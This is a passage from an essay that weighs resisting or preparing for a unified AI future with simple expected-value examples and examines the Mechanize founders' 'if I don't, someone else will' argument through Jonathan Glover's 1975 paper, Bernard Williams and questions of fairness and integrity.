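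Now suppose that nobody can change the probability of 0.8 or the character of the result. Resisting and helping are then both pointless, because each requires a sacrifice and changes nothing. If helping could instead raise the probability to 0.9 but required a sacrifice of 1 unit, it would be worthwhile only if the unified outcome were more than 10 units better than the multipolar one.

People might instead try to improve the unified outcome, for example by making a unified AI kinder or easier to correct. Suppose this work would make that outcome 2 units better and use resources worth 1 unit. If the probability of unification is 0.8, the expected gain is 1.6 units, so the work is worth doing. If the probability is 0.3, the expected gain is only 0.6 units, which is less than the resources are worth.

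The case for trying to improve the outcome depends on how likely unification is, while the case for resisting depends on how much resistance would lower that probability. A fall from 0.95 to 0.75 would justify resistance just as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.6, so the high likelihood of unification alone is not a good reason to give up resisting.

Mechanize's founders offer some evidence that resistance often changes the final outcome very little. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the attempt collapsed within five years. However, the founders chose these cases to support their argument, and a fair estimate of what resistance achieves would also have to include attempts that succeeded.

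People could also resist unification and prepare for it at the same time. If they resist, improving the unified outcome still gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units, more than the 1 unit it takes. But improving that outcome also gives people less reason to avoid it, so resistance is worthwhile only if the multipolar outcome was originally more than 7 units better, rather than more than 5.

The probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 are forecasts that biologists, economists or engineers might correct. The difference between M and U is a value judgment, because people who agree about what each world would be like may still disagree about which is better. The 2 units of improvement and the cost of 1 combine forecasts with value judgments, because someone must predict what the work would change and then decide how much the change matters.

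The example leaves out several things that could reverse the decision. It treats unification in 2040 the same as unification in 2140, though a century's delay would matter enormously to people alive now. It ignores fairness, because a total can rise while a few people take all the gains and everyone else ends up worse off. It also ignores consent. If joining a unified whole would be good for somebody who has refused to join, the benefit is counted despite the refusal. It also sets no moral limit on what a person may take part in, which matters most when somebody else is ready to do the same work.

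### "If I don't, someone else will"

Mechanize's founders say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses.

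Glover points out that if this excuse works, it will excuse almost anything, because someone is always willing to be a hired killer or, in the South Africa of the time, the chief torturer for the police. Most of us would not take the excuse seriously from a torturer, but it is hard to answer if we judge actions by their consequences, as Glover does. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, explains that on his view an action that really makes no difference is not wrong. He would therefore not assume that a chemist who sells nerve gas is guilty if a rival would have made the same sale.

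Glover does think that people often mistake a small difference for none. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit goes home thinking he has harmed no one, but the villagers have again lost all their lunches. Glover concludes that if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

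An election is different, because an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning by thousands does not change who wins. The pace of AI development is more like the beans. If 1,000 engineers together bring full automation forward by 1,000 days, each brings it forward by about a day, even if nobody could say which day. But the principle does not refute the scientist's excuse. If an equally good engineer would immediately replace anyone who refused, one refusal would not delay automation at all.

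Glover thinks the reply "What if everyone did that?" fails because the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every qualified scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if scientists accepted such jobs only when somebody equally capable would otherwise have taken them, the result would be the same as if they had refused.

Glover finds side effects more promising. A scientist who refuses the job can look for useful research to do instead, which the person who takes the job might never have done. Refusing on principle may influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job while disapproving of it may also lead to habits of dishonesty or to self-disgust. Some effects build on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people lose confidence in a currency, they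 sell it, which makes others lose confidence too. Refusals might spread through a profession in the same way, though it is hard to predict when.

Glover admits that side effects will not always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good by accepting. Glover also considers the objection that his view would be disastrous if it spread, because most people do not think subtly and tend to favour themselves. He replies that people are not that dim. An anti-litter poster showed falling scraps of paper, each captioned with the claim that it would make no difference by itself, and people who knew no philosophy understood the point. Even so, the risk of favouring oneself is a good reason to be careful when a company profits from concluding that its work changes nothing.

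Fairness may be a separate reason to refuse. If several people are pushing a car uphill and one stops, the others have to push harder. Glover thinks that is unfair in a way that failing to vote is not, since one person not voting doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. The Pomona notes reply that not doing your share might be unfair even if nobody has to work harder. An AI company that raced ahead while its rivals kept an agreement to slow down would be acting unfairly on either view, because it would benefit from their restraint.

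Other people reject the job because they refuse to do the harm themselves. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Bernard Williams defended a similar concern for integrity with the example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if he shoots one. Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should accept. Glover objects that if he refuses, other people die so that he can keep his hands clean. He adds that we can admire somebody who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think that he made the wrong decision.

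This objection has much less force when someone else really will do the work. The traveller can save nineteen people by taking part. But an engineer whose job would otherwise go to someone equally good saves nobody by taking it and harms nobody by refusing it, so even a modest moral reason to stay out can decide the matter. The salary may still be an ordinary reason to take the job, but it concerns the engineer's own life rather than the future of humanity.
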